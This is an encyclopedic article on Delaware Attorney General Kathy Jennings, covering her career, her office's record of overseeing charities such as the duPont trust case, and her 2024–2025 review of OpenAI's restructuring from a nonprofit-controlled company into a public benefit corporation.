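# Kathy Jennings as Delaware Attorney General and her oversight of charities, including OpenAI

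## Jennings's career and the office she holds

Kathy Jennings is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has been Attorney General of Delaware since January 1, 2019. She made her career as a criminal prosecutor, and in November 2026 she won a third four-year term. As Attorney General, she also oversees the state's charities. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a Delaware nonprofit, so it had to satisfy her office when it reorganized its business in 2025. It also had to satisfy the Attorney General of California, where it has its headquarters.

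### From trial lawyer to Attorney General

Jennings grew up in Wilmington, the state's largest city, and finished law school at Villanova in 1978. She then joined the Delaware Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, and stayed for 16 years. According to the department's press release on her later return, *Biden Names Seasoned Prosecutor as State Prosecutor* (2011), she handled everything from misdemeanors to homicides and spent time in charge of the rape, felony screening and trial units. She was the second woman in the criminal division. The first taught her how to try a case, according to NYU Law's *In Abrams Lecture, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings discusses her sweeping public* (2022).

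Her best-known case from those years was the 1989 prosecution of the serial killer Steven Pennell, who murdered five women, according to *About AG Jennings*, her official Delaware Department of Justice biography. Jennings worked on the case with a fellow prosecutor, the FBI, and county and state police. It was the first case in which a Delaware court admitted DNA analysis into evidence.

Jennings was Chief Deputy Attorney General in 1993 and 1994, second in command to Attorney General Charles Oberly. She helped create a Consumer Fraud Division, which was about the closest her early career came to policing charities. When Oberly left office, he and Jennings opened a law practice in Wilmington. For about the next 16 years, she represented companies and individuals in criminal defense, white-collar, regulatory and civil cases.

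She returned in November 2011, when Attorney General Beau Biden made her State Prosecutor, the head of the criminal division. She kept the post under his successor, Matt Denn. Her biography credits her with winning legislation in this period to end mandatory life sentences for drug crimes and to restore driving privileges to people with drug convictions so they could work.

In January 2017, Matthew Meyer, then the New Castle County executive and now Delaware's governor, appointed Jennings the county's chief administrative officer. She managed more than 1,500 employees and a $284 million budget, and ran public safety. She resigned after a year to run for Attorney General, according to WHYY's *New Castle County leader to run for Delaware attorney general*.

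Jennings won a four-way Democratic primary in September 2018 with 57% of the vote. Schmidt reports in *Kathy Jennings is Democrats pick in Attorney General primary* that she admitted she differed little from her rivals on policy and attributed her win to experience. In November she beat Bernard Pepukayi, a longtime Democrat running as a Republican, with 61%. Delaware Public Media's *Jennings wins Delaware Attorney General's race* (2018) quotes her promise of a justice system "fairer and more equal for everyone." The ACLU of Delaware, whose legal director ran against her eight years later, welcomed her pledges to open up the department's data, support shorter mandatory minimum sentences and oppose the return of the death penalty.

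### An unusually broad office

The Delaware Attorney General's office prosecutes all felonies and almost all misdemeanors in the state, as WHYY's *Delaware election 2026* (2026) explains. Most American states leave prosecution to local district attorneys. The office also acts as lawyer to every state agency, enforces consumer law and investigates every shooting by police. It has about 500 staff according to WHYY, or "more than 450" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *About The Office*.

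Roughly 2 million companies operate under Delaware's corporate law (Baker, 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware’s race for AG*), in a state of about one million people. Most do their business elsewhere. They register in Delaware for its law and its courts, and Delaware law governs the duties of their directors wherever their offices are. The same is true of nonprofit corporations. The Attorney General can bring civil actions against companies, but she does not supervise them from day to day, and a staff of 500 could not do so. In practice she has to choose which few to look at.

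Jennings has had trouble keeping enough lawyers. In 2025 she told the legislature's budget committee that her department was "critically understaffed," with 31 of its 243 attorney posts vacant. The figures appear in the transcript of an August 2026 debate published by the local news site Spotlight Delaware (2026). Jennings blamed pay, saying that a deputy with ten years in the office can still earn less than a beginner at a private firm in Wilmington. The lawyers unionized and won raises of 20% over three years, as Delaware Public Media's *Delaware AG candidates touch of DOJ staffing, gun violence prevention during debate* (2026) also reported. Jennings said vacancies had since fallen "dramatically" but gave no number. Her opponent Dwayne Bensing replied that the shortage should never have reached that point and that it had sent public work to expensive private firms.

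### What she has done with it

Jennings calls public safety the most important part of the job, "above all else." In the 2026 debate she claimed that Delaware had had its six safest years for violent crime since the state's records began, and credited, among other things, centers that trace guns used in crimes. Bensing pointed out that crime had also fallen nationally, which makes Jennings's share of the credit hard to measure. Shooting deaths in Delaware fell from 82 in 2022 to 47 in 2025. On police misconduct, Jennings said she had prosecuted police officers 15 times, more than any of her predecessors, while Bensing said that police had shot and killed more than 20 people without Jennings's office charging anyone.

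On the civil side, Delaware Public Media's *Attorney General Kathy Jennings to seek third term in 2026* (2025) lists successful defenses of gun laws, a fight over abortion rights in the town of Seaford, and the largest environmental and pharmaceutical settlements in the state's history. Jennings says she has brought in $250 million for addiction treatment. She often works with other states on consumer cases, as in the July 2026 settlement over a data breach at the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which the Delaware Department of Justice (2026) announced. Baker describes her approach as "relatively traditional" and sees one departure from her predecessors, the number of lawsuits she has filed against the federal government.

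By August 2026, Jennings had sued the second Trump administration about 60 times, nearly always as one of a group of Democratic attorneys general. The group's victories include a Supreme Court ruling on birthright citizenship, which the Delaware Department of Justice (2026) announced on June 30, 2026. Jennings says the states have won 90% of the suits and preserved $1 billion in federal money for Delaware.

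Bensing complained that these are "group projects" to which she adds a signature, and that none of them was filed in Delaware. The department's own press releases give him some support. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings sues Trump to block election interference* (2026) names only Jennings as suing in its headline, but it describes a suit by a coalition of 24 states that she joined. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings sues to block Trump Administration’s attempts to hike health insurance* (2026) likewise describes a suit that a coalition of 19 attorneys general filed in California.

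Jennings called the charge "flat out false." She said her office had led some of the suits over funding and had to show harm to Delaware before joining any. Appeals from Delaware's federal court go to the Third Circuit, where no Democratic attorney general wants to argue. That explains the choice of courts but not who writes the briefs, which she had discussed more candidly in an interview with Spotlight Delaware early in 2025. She said then that the bigger states lead most of the time because they have the resources. Her own Impact Litigation Unit consisted of two lawyers, who also handled opioid, social media and antitrust cases.

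Bensing was probably right about who does most of the work, but signing on can still benefit a state. Since June 2025, when the Supreme Court curbed nationwide injunctions, a state that stays out of a suit may get nothing from the order that ends it. In November 2026, a federal court in Rhode Island protected $1.1 million in public safety grants to Delaware, according to the Delaware Department of Justice (2026).

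One of Jennings's disputes with the federal government took place in Delaware, and she lost it. Federal prosecutors subpoenaed state labor records that Jennings believed would be used to single out Latino and other business owners, and her office resisted for almost a year. Bensing said her department had not taken the obvious first step of moving to quash the subpoena, and that the chief judge had scolded it. Jennings did not dispute the loss and called the dispute "a fight worth fighting."

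### The 2026 election

Jennings announced in February 2025 that she would run again, and two Democrats challenged her. Bensing, a civil rights lawyer, campaigned against what The Advocate summarized as entrenched political power and corporate influence. Patty Rickman, a business owner and survivor of domestic violence, would have been the first Delaware attorney general who was not a lawyer. Money linked to the AI industry paid for advertising in the campaign, and there was a dispute about OpenAI, but the August debate was mostly about guns, drunk driving, homelessness and police records.

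Jennings easily won the September 15 Democratic primary (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*), with 71.2% of the vote to Bensing's 23.7% and Rickman's 5.1%. On November 3 she beat the Republican Dave Graham, an Army veteran who had entered the race only in late August.

| Contest | Jennings | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 primary | 57% | LaKresha Roberts, 22% |
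| 2018 general | 61% | Bernard Pepukayi, 39% |
| 2022 primary | unopposed | none |
| 2022 general | 53.8% | Julianne Murray, 46.2% |
| 2026 primary | 71.2% | Dwayne Bensing, 23.7% |
| 2026 general | 63.6% | Dave Graham, 36.4% |

The November figure is weaker evidence of support for Jennings than it seems, because Democrats won every statewide office that day, as they have in every election cycle since 2016 (Baker, 2026, *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*). The primary is better evidence because Democrats could reject her there without electing a Republican, and seven in ten chose to keep her. Neither result shows what voters thought of any single case, since they were voting on her whole record.

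### Charitable purpose, and who speaks for the beneficiaries

Unlike a business corporation, which exists to serve its owners, a charity has no owners. Its founding documents state a public aim, such as running a hospital or relieving poverty, and the law requires the charity to use its assets for that aim. This aim is its charitable purpose, which people at the organization usually call the mission. Directors may pay salaries, sell property and make bad decisions in good faith, but they may not give the charity's wealth to private persons or quietly put it to another use.

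Someone must be able to enforce that rule, but charities have no shareholders to do it. If a company's directors loot it, its shareholders can sue them in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about corporations, trusts and charities. A charity's beneficiaries are typically a large and changing group, such as a hospital's future patients. No single beneficiary has a distinct stake that a court would recognize, and if everyone with an interest could sue, the charity might spend its money on lawyers. Donors usually cannot sue either once they have given. The law therefore lets one public official act for all the beneficiaries. In Delaware that official is the Attorney General, who can investigate a charity and take it to court.

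A weakness of this arrangement is that beneficiaries can rarely go to court in the Attorney General's place if she decides not to act or settles for too little. Their remaining check on her is to vote against her, which only Delaware voters can do.

OpenAI's founders set up its nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., as a Delaware corporation in December 2015 to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of the public and not for anyone's private gain. The organization later described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Jennings therefore represents everyone as a beneficiary in this case.

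Donations fell far short of the cost of the computing power OpenAI wanted. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the business and investors' returns were capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the largest outside backer. In November 2023 the board used its control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but that control proved fragile when staff and investors revolted and he returned within days.

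OpenAI's business had been for-profit since 2019, with a charity in charge of it, so news reports, including Baker's, are imprecise when they describe 2025 as the year OpenAI went from nonprofit to for-profit, as they often do. The charity held control of the business and a claim on any profits above the caps, and both were legally charitable assets. Jennings's job was to object to any reorganization that gave up either one for too little in return, because that would have taken something from the charity's beneficiaries.

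### Reading a prosecutor's career for clues about charities

Little in her career before 2019 bears directly on charity oversight. Her official biography names safety, equal justice and the opioid epidemic as her priorities, and does not mention charities. She has spent decades in a field where most cases are settled by negotiation, including about 16 years on the defense side, advising the kind of client an attorney general investigates. In the 2022 lecture at NYU she urged people to build consensus and "sit down at the table" with those who disagree. A person with that background might well prefer an agreement with conditions to a trial. Her office's vacancies are another reason to settle, because a long lawsuit against a rich opponent is hard to staff with one post in eight empty.

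All of this is a guess based on temperament and budget, and it could easily be wrong. She has also shown, about 60 times, that she will sue a far more powerful opponent when other states share the work. Only her dealings with actual charities, not the rest of her career, can show how much she would demand from a charity's board before agreeing to anything and whether she would keep checking afterward.

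## Her office's record with charities and nonprofits

Delaware has no separate charity regulator. The Delaware Department of Justice lists divisions for families, for fraud and consumer protection, and for civil rights and public trust, but none for charities. Lawyers with other duties oversee charities, and much of their power to do so comes from court decisions made before Jennings took office.

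### Suing over a charity's assets

Howard Hughes, the aviation tycoon, founded a medical research institute in Delaware in 1953 and became its sole trustee. He died in 1976 without naming a successor, and the committee running the institute then rewrote its founding certificate to abolish the trustee's post. Delaware's Attorney General and the administrator of Hughes's estate sued together over who should control the institute. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the administrator because only the Attorney General can sue to enforce a charitable trust. The institute had conceded that the Attorney General could sue.

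So a dispute over a charity's assets or control is enough to bring the Attorney General into court, but winning is harder. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a family foundation whose president, Fred Kirby, also chaired the company Alleghany. Tax law required the foundation to sell most of its Alleghany stock, which made up 80% of its assets. In 1985 it swapped 1.1 million Alleghany shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Alleghany's bankers had asked for a discount and the foundation's lawyer for a premium, and they settled on the market price. The foundation never hired a bank to judge whether the deal was fair.

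Attorney General Charles Oberly, Jennings's boss at the time, asked for independent directors and a fairness opinion. He wanted the court to apply trust law, which bans nearly all self-dealing by trustees. The court applied corporate law, found the swap fair and ruled against him on every claim. Oberly had accused the directors of disloyalty but had not asked the court to remove them or undo the deal, which the justices found hard to reconcile.

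The opinion did give later attorneys general a test they could use. People who control a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets," and they exceed their powers if they do something that clearly threatens either. But judges will not second-guess a valid decision just because it was unwise, so an attorney general has a weak case against a merely mediocre deal. She has to show a threat to the charitable purpose or the assets, or that an insider profited. Jennings had to consider that test when she negotiated with OpenAI, because a judge would probably have applied it if the talks had failed.

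### Changing what a gift is for

When a charitable gift outlives its purpose, a court can redirect the money to something close to what the donor wanted under a doctrine called cy pres (roughly, "as near as possible"). The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) allows this only if the purpose has become unlawful or the trust has otherwise stopped serving any charitable purpose. The Court of Chancery must then modify or end the trust and apply the property consistently with the donor's charitable purposes, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. An earlier version, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 35, Part IV, Title 12*, also let the court act when a purpose had become "impractical," which is much easier to argue.

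The 2023 text does not mention the Attorney General. Her role in these cases comes from a general rule in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Trustees of the New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952) that she is usually a necessary party to suits about how a charitable trust is run. A separate section of the Delaware Code (2022) requires trustees to notify her, among others, when they want to end a charitable trust without going to court. If someone objects, the trustees must give notice again and wait six months, which leaves time to ask the Court of Chancery to stop them.

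Attorneys general have used this position to oppose requests, as in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Estate of du Pont*, where a hospital asked to spend a bequest in a way the will had not contemplated. The court can also refuse on its own, as it did in *In re Latimer Trust* (2013), when a cemetery and a trustee wanted to modify a trust from 1924. Both cases predate Jennings's time in office. The statute covers trusts, so the duty in *Oberly* matters more for a charity set up as a corporation.

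### Selling a nonprofit hospital

Delaware law is much more specific about health care. The *Not-for-profit Healthcare Conversion Act* applies when a nonprofit hospital, nursing home or health insurer sells a material part of its assets to a for-profit buyer or gives such a buyer control. It also applies when the nonprofit substantially changes its certificate in a way that affects its charitable intent.

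The nonprofit must notify the Attorney General in writing at least 180 days before closing. She initially determines how much of its market value belongs to the public, and the Court of Chancery must approve her figure. That money goes to a new foundation for the state's unmet health needs, with 9 to 15 directors whom the governor appoints and the state Senate confirms. Nobody who managed the old nonprofit may help run the foundation, which must publish an annual report.

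In July 2026 the state banned for-profit takeovers of nonprofit acute care hospitals until July 1, 2028. Delaware News (2026) presents the ban as a way to protect affordability, access and quality while the state works on a longer-term solution. Any such deal is void, and the Attorney General can seek an injunction. The ban presumes that a buyer has control if it holds 25% of the votes, can appoint a single board member or can veto major decisions. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2026) also permanently extends the notice requirement to sales and leases of a hospital's main land and buildings to for-profit owners. According to its summary, the law now covers deals made through affiliates so that buyers cannot use shell companies to avoid review.

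Other nonprofits face no similar requirements. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in DELAWARE*, a survey of state rules, finds that Delaware does not generally require charities to notify the Attorney General when they sell their assets. In the OpenAI review, Jennings therefore had no statutory notice period and no set procedure for valuing what belonged to the public.

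### Fundraising, and the register Delaware lacks

The *Delaware Charitable/Fraternal Solicitation Act of 1996* protects donors when someone asks for money by saying it will go to charity. Deception is illegal even if nobody believes it. Fundraisers must name themselves and the charity, and paid ones must disclose that they are paid. If a donor asks what share of a gift will reach the charity, they must answer. Paid fundraisers must also keep their contracts and records for three years after a contract ends. The Attorney General enforces the act with her consumer-fraud powers, which let her seek injunctions and civil penalties. A charity is liable for a hired fundraiser's lies only if it knew about them beforehand or intended fraud.

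Delaware does not require charities to register, according to *Charitable Solicitation Laws*, a guide from Harbor Compliance, a company that handles such filings. Attorney General Beau Biden tried to change that in 2014. His Consumer Protection Unit drafted a bill that would have required most charities that raise money in the state to register and submit their federal tax returns every year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Biden, Legislators Target Charities Fraud* (2014). Some would also have needed audits. The office expected between 1,000 and 2,500 charities to register, and their fees of $10 to $100 would have paid for a public database and staff to monitor it. The state's nonprofit association backed the bill.

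Without one, the office receives no annual filings that a lawyer could check for, say, a sudden jump in executive pay. Charities' federal tax returns are public, but someone has to decide to look at them. In practice, supervision has to start with a complaint, an audit, a news story or a call from another state. Biden's bill would have closed only part of the gap, because it covered charities that ask for money in Delaware and would have missed many that only incorporate there.

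### Fraud and theft since 2019

Press releases and local news show few charity cases from Jennings's years in office: two multistate fraud settlements, a guilty plea for theft, a criminal referral and a long fight over a trust. Of the five announcements on the Delaware Department of Justice's Impact Litigation page from September 24 to November 6, 2026, only one is about a charity. The office may do little about charities, or it may work quietly. If a board changes course after a call from a deputy attorney general, nobody has much reason to announce it. Court dockets could also hold cases that never made the news.

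The largest fraud case was against Associated Community Services, a telephone fundraising firm, which settled in March 2021 with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and nearly 40 states, including Delaware. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Frosh and Secretary of State Wobensmith Join 38 States* (2021) reports 1.3 billion deceptive calls, which brought in more than $110 million. More than 180,000 of the calls went to Delawareans, according to the Associated Press' *Delaware among states that stopped alleged fundraising scam* (2021). Delaware requires telemarketers to register, but the callers had not. Delaware does not join every such case. The FTC's partners in a suit against another alleged sham fundraising operation were New York, Virginia, Minnesota and New Jersey (FTC, 2020).

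On October 2, 2025, less than four weeks before she finished her review of OpenAI, Jennings announced a settlement with Kars-R-Us, which collected donated cars for a breast cancer charity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *DOJ joins Federal Trade Commission, coalition of 19 states* (2025) sets out the complaint. More than 84,000 people donated vehicles after advertisements promised free and low-cost cancer screenings. Of the more than $45 million the company raised between 2017 and 2022, only $126,815 paid for screenings, and about $34.9 million went to Kars-R-Us, its operators and its vendors.

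The proposed order banned the company's former president from fundraising for life and set a $3.9 million judgment, partly suspended because the defendants could not pay. The full judgment is less than a tenth of what the company raised. Delaware was again one of many plaintiffs, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it led the case.

The theft case involved CAMP Rehoboth, an LGBTQ community center in Rehoboth Beach, Delaware. The Cape Gazette's *Past CAMP Rehoboth employee indicted over financial fraud* (2024) reports that an audit released in August 2022 disclosed an investigation into possibly counterfeit reimbursements to an employee. In February 2024 the center's former health and wellness director reached a plea agreement with Jennings's office. According to CAMP Rehoboth, he agreed to plead guilty to felony theft and repay $176,199.78, and prosecutors expected to recommend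 two years in prison.

In another case, the state auditor, Lydia York, abandoned an audit of Code Purple Kent County, a homelessness charity, because her team could not verify that its documents were accurate and authentic. The charity had received nearly $1 million in additional state money over two years. York's preliminary analysis pointed to possible fraud, and CoastTV reports that Jennings referred the matter to her White Collar Crime Unit. A referral is not a charge, and the charity may have an explanation.

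Jennings also urged the commission that distributes Delaware's opioid settlement money to pause payments to charities that treat addiction. In a letter quoted by Spotlight Delaware, she wrote that some of their spending was "rife with potential for fraud, waste, and abuse." She was willing to delay funding for a cause she had made a priority, and to say so publicly, but she was protecting public funds, which is a different job from protecting a charity's own assets for its beneficiaries.

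All these cases involved simple allegations that somebody had lied to donors or misused money. The OpenAI review was about a charity's control and purpose, and a good record against crooked fundraisers is poor evidence of how an office will handle such questions. The duPont trust is a much closer comparison to the OpenAI review.

### The duPont trust

Industrialist Alfred I. duPont was born in Delaware, spent most of his life there and retired to Florida, where he died in 1935. His will created a charitable trust in Florida for the medical care of children and the elderly. The trust funds the Nemours Foundation and its children's hospitals. The will broadly names the residents of only one state, Delaware, as beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Jennings can fight for Nemours funding, appeals court rules* (2024).

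Delaware first sued in the 1970s. Nakamura's *Delaware v. Florida First National Bank of Jacksonville* summarizes the state's claims, which ranged from conflicts of interest to imprudent management. In 1980, a court approved the resulting agreement, under which Nemours could spend no more than half of the trust's annual distributions outside Delaware.

Later attorneys general returned to the dispute. In 2012 Biden won permission to intervene when the trustees wanted to split the trust in two for tax reasons, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware’s Motion to Intervene in DuPont Trust Case Granted by Florida Court* (2012). His successor, Matt Denn, sued Nemours in federal court in Florida, accusing it of squandering money meant for Delawareans, according to Courthouse News.

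Jennings sued the trustees and the foundation in Florida's state courts for breach of contract and breach of trust, alleging that they had misclassified spending to stay within the 1980 limit. Florida's Attorney General intervened to argue that Delaware's Attorney General had no authority to enforce the trust, and the trial court ruled against Jennings. Analysis Group (2026), a consulting firm that her lawyers hired, gives the fullest account of the suit.

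An appeals court reversed that ruling on May 31, 2024, deciding only that she could sue. Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Can Sue Nemours Trust Over Children’s Hospital Funding* (2024) describes her claim that Nemours was misallocating millions of dollars in patient payments to children's hospitals in other states. Her side still had to prove the claim from financial records, so an accounting expert, with Analysis Group's help, reviewed the spending state by state and testified at a deposition.

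The case settled shortly before trial. On October 2, 2026, the trust, the foundation and Jennings's office announced that Delaware's children would get $950 million over 11 years (Delaware Department of Justice, *A.I. duPont Charitable Trust, Nemours Foundation, and DOJ Launch Historic Agreement*, 2026). Florida, which had fought her right to sue, was a party to the agreement. According to the website Goodlede's summary of Stonesifer's news report, *Delaware secures $950M settlement from Nemours Foundation over du Pont trust* (2026), at least $237.5 million is for Nemours's own Delaware campus, and a five-member committee will set the rules for grants.

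This suit is the best evidence, from before or after the OpenAI review, that Jennings will fight over a charity's purpose. She sued a rich institution in another state's courts, lost, appealed, and continued the case until shortly before trial. The suit was largely her own, unlike the multistate cases in which Delaware was one plaintiff among dozens. But she inherited the dispute, along with a written agreement that contained a specific number for her to enforce.

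The quality of the settlement is harder to judge. It comes to about $86 million a year, but Nemours might have spent some of that in Delaware anyway, so the gain could be much smaller. The money is also mainly for children, although duPont's will provided for the elderly too. The 1980 agreement had seemed clear until the two sides disagreed about which expenses counted toward its limit. A later attorney general may have to go back to court, depending partly on how carefully the new agreement defines its terms and whether anyone in Delaware checks the accounts each year.

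## What Jennings said about the OpenAI review

Jennings began reviewing OpenAI while the duPont suit was still in the courts. In that suit she had a written agreement to enforce, but for OpenAI she had only a one-sentence mission and press reports of a plan the company had not yet published.

### The first letter, October 2024

In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings dates the start of her review to October 9, 2024. That October she wrote to OpenAI's lawyers about reports that the nonprofit might become a for-profit company. She asked to review the terms of any deal "prior to its consummation," according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). She argued that OpenAI's "current beneficiaries" had an interest in keeping charitable assets from passing to private interests "without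 due consideration."

To a lawyer, "consideration" can mean careful thought or what one side of a bargain pays the other. Either way, Jennings wanted to see the terms first and make sure nobody gave the charity's property away too cheaply or too casually. She was not opposing a conversion. The lines Axios quoted do not mention safety or identify the beneficiaries. Because she was writing to opposing lawyers rather than the public, the letter is fairly good evidence of what worried her at the start.

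Jennings's letter was polite, but OpenAI had reason to take it seriously. The company had promised investors that it would convert within two years or let them take their money back, so a slow review could hurt it almost as much as a lawsuit. Jennings had asked about assets, and Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, mostly addressed them in his response, saying that any restructuring would leave the nonprofit in existence with "full value" for its stake.

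### A brief in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, xAI, sued OpenAI in federal court in California, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose. He wanted a preliminary injunction, which would stop the restructuring until the court decided the case. Around the turn of the year, Jennings filed a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets someone outside a lawsuit inform the judge. She disclosed that Delaware was investigating OpenAI's move away from nonprofit status, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

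At about the same time, OpenAI published its plan for a new public benefit corporation to run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers who had campaigned against the restructuring, explains that attorneys general oversee nonprofits, so they would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business once the nonprofit lost control of it. Jennings therefore had her own authority to protect as well as the charity's money.

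Musk's side welcomed Jennings's investigation but told the judge that it came too late and could not protect the plaintiffs, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). Musk had a point about the timing, since OpenAI has had a for-profit arm since 2019 and Jennings dates her review only to late 2024. He was also right that she would not protect him, because her job is to represent the charity's beneficiaries, whose interests may differ a good deal from those of a co-founder with a competing company.

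California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was less involved in the case. Musk wanted Bonta's office to join the lawsuit, but it declined in April 2025 because it did not see how the lawsuit served the state's public interest, Tong reported for Reuters in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. By then the judge had denied the injunction.

### Who changed OpenAI's mind in May 2025?

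On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped its first plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. Sam Altman told employees that the board had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the offices of both attorneys general, according to Fortune (2025).

Jennings's October announcement attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and leaves out the civic leaders. The Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users* mentions both the attorneys general and legal attacks from Musk and other groups. All of these pressures were real, and it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Altman had a reason to be gracious about two officials who could still object to his new plan, and Jennings was by then running for a third term.

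Jennings's description of the new plan was also a little generous. She wrote that OpenAI would create a PBC "within the nonprofit corporation," which makes the business sound like part of the charity. The PBC is a separate company, and the nonprofit received about 26% of its shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The nonprofit controls the PBC through special rights, mainly the right to appoint its directors, rather than through majority ownership.

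### The letter about young users, September 2025

On September 5, 2025, Jennings and Bonta wrote to Taylor about people who had died after long conversations with chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself in April, and his parents had sued OpenAI in August. The two officials also cited a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They had met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington earlier that week.

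Jennings and Bonta based their authority on charity law. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so its recapitalization was "subject to review" to protect its beneficiaries and mission, according to the summary of the letter in *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025). Jennings and Bonta had requested information about OpenAI's current safety precautions and governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. They now urged the company to "amplify safety" as the talks continued.

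The Financial Times described this as a threat to block the restructuring. The phrases it quotes are milder, although calling safety "non-negotiable" during a negotiation is strong language. Jennings and Bonta had little need to make an explicit threat while OpenAI was waiting for their answer. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta later pointed out that the pending review gave OpenAI an incentive to change ChatGPT. But the letter did not prompt everything OpenAI did that month, since the company had announced parental controls three days before Jennings and Bonta sent it.

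### Charity law or consumer law

The attorneys general first treated chatbots' harm to children as a consumer-protection problem. Eleven days before the September letter, 44 of them wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies about children's safety. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025) lists that letter under consumer protection. Jennings and Bonta repeated its concerns in September but added a different legal basis. They wrote that safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and promised that both their offices would hold the company to it.

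So safety entered as both. The worry came from consumer protection, while the duty they claimed to enforce came from charity law.

Under consumer law, an attorney general mostly examines how a company treated its customers, such as whether it misled parents about what ChatGPT would say to a teenager. Charity law lets her ask whether the nonprofit's directors were serving the mission when they allowed a release at all. Suppose OpenAI released a model with honest warnings, and a buyer used it to attack a hospital's computers. The buyer would have no complaint as a consumer, and neither would the patients, who were never customers. But if the directors had ignored the danger to beat a competitor, Jennings could argue that they had betrayed the charity's purpose.

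Before the recapitalization, OpenAI's for-profit arm had bound itself by contract to put the mission first, and the nonprofit's board had full control of it. Not For Private Gain argued in a May 2025 letter to both attorneys general that they could supervise that board and so indirectly reach what the business did. The argument is now narrower and depends on the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors and on its Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle step in if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

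A Delaware judge might not accept this theory. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, Jennings would have to show a clear threat to the charity's purpose or assets, and directors who had read the safety tests and made a defensible choice would probably win. The theory is more useful for getting information and concessions from a company that wants something from her than for winning a trial over one model.

An appeal to charitable mission also works only against OpenAI and other AI developers that a charity controls. The September letter obscures this limit because it demands safe deployment from "OpenAI – and the AI industry" and cites OpenAI's mission as the reason, although that mission does not bind Google or Meta. Jennings had no charitable mission to invoke when she joined other states in raising safety concerns about the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2026. The Delaware Department of Justice's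 *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) presents similar worries about children purely as consumer protection.

### Three aims and some praise, October 2025

On October 28, 2025, Jennings announced that she would not object to the recapitalization. She was now addressing the public, and she was defending a decision where before she had been asking for something. She listed three aims, which she said had guided her since the review began:

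1. OpenAI's "public safety mission" should come first, and the PBC's financial interests should not dilute it.
2. The nonprofit should keep control of the PBC.
3. The nonprofit should get fair treatment in the deal, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

The third aim is the closest to her October 2024 letter, but it adds technology. A nonprofit with a mission about advanced AI may need to use and study the models, which a large endowment alone would not allow. The second aim addresses OpenAI's December 2024 plan. Safety now comes first, though the quoted lines of her first letter do not mention it.

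Her claim to have held all three aims from the start is therefore doubtful, at least as a matter of emphasis. But Axios quoted only a few lines of her letter, and she could have raised safety elsewhere in it or in a meeting. By September 2025 she and Bonta were describing months of work on "rigorous and robust oversight of OpenAI's safety mission," so the deaths were not what first brought safety into the review. The deaths probably made it harder for either official to approve a deal that covered only shares and board seats.

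Jennings's own phrase, "public safety mission," sounds like a career prosecutor's description of OpenAI. It is narrower than OpenAI's actual mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. At other times she described the mission more loosely. In an interview with Delaware Public Media (2025), published six days after the announcement, she said the purpose was "to utilize artificial intelligence to benefit all of humanity." She named only two aims there, that this mission should continue and that the nonprofit should have enough capital to fulfill it.

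Almost any AI company could claim to use AI for people's benefit. Not For Private Gain makes this criticism of OpenAI's recent descriptions of its mission, and it also applies to Jennings's description. If useful products are enough to fulfill the mission, the mission can hardly ever require OpenAI to withhold one. The formal announcement describes the mission more carefully and includes "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. An attorney general who wanted to challenge the release of a model would need to rely on those words.

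Jennings also praised OpenAI. She called it "the world leader in the artificial intelligence industry" and said the deal would let it remain "a global innovator and one of the world's largest nonprofits." She looked forward to better access to information for underserved communities and faster medical research. Some of this is the usual courtesy at the end of a negotiation. The praise also fits her third aim, because the nonprofit's wealth is now mostly shares in the business, so its beneficiaries gain if the business does well.

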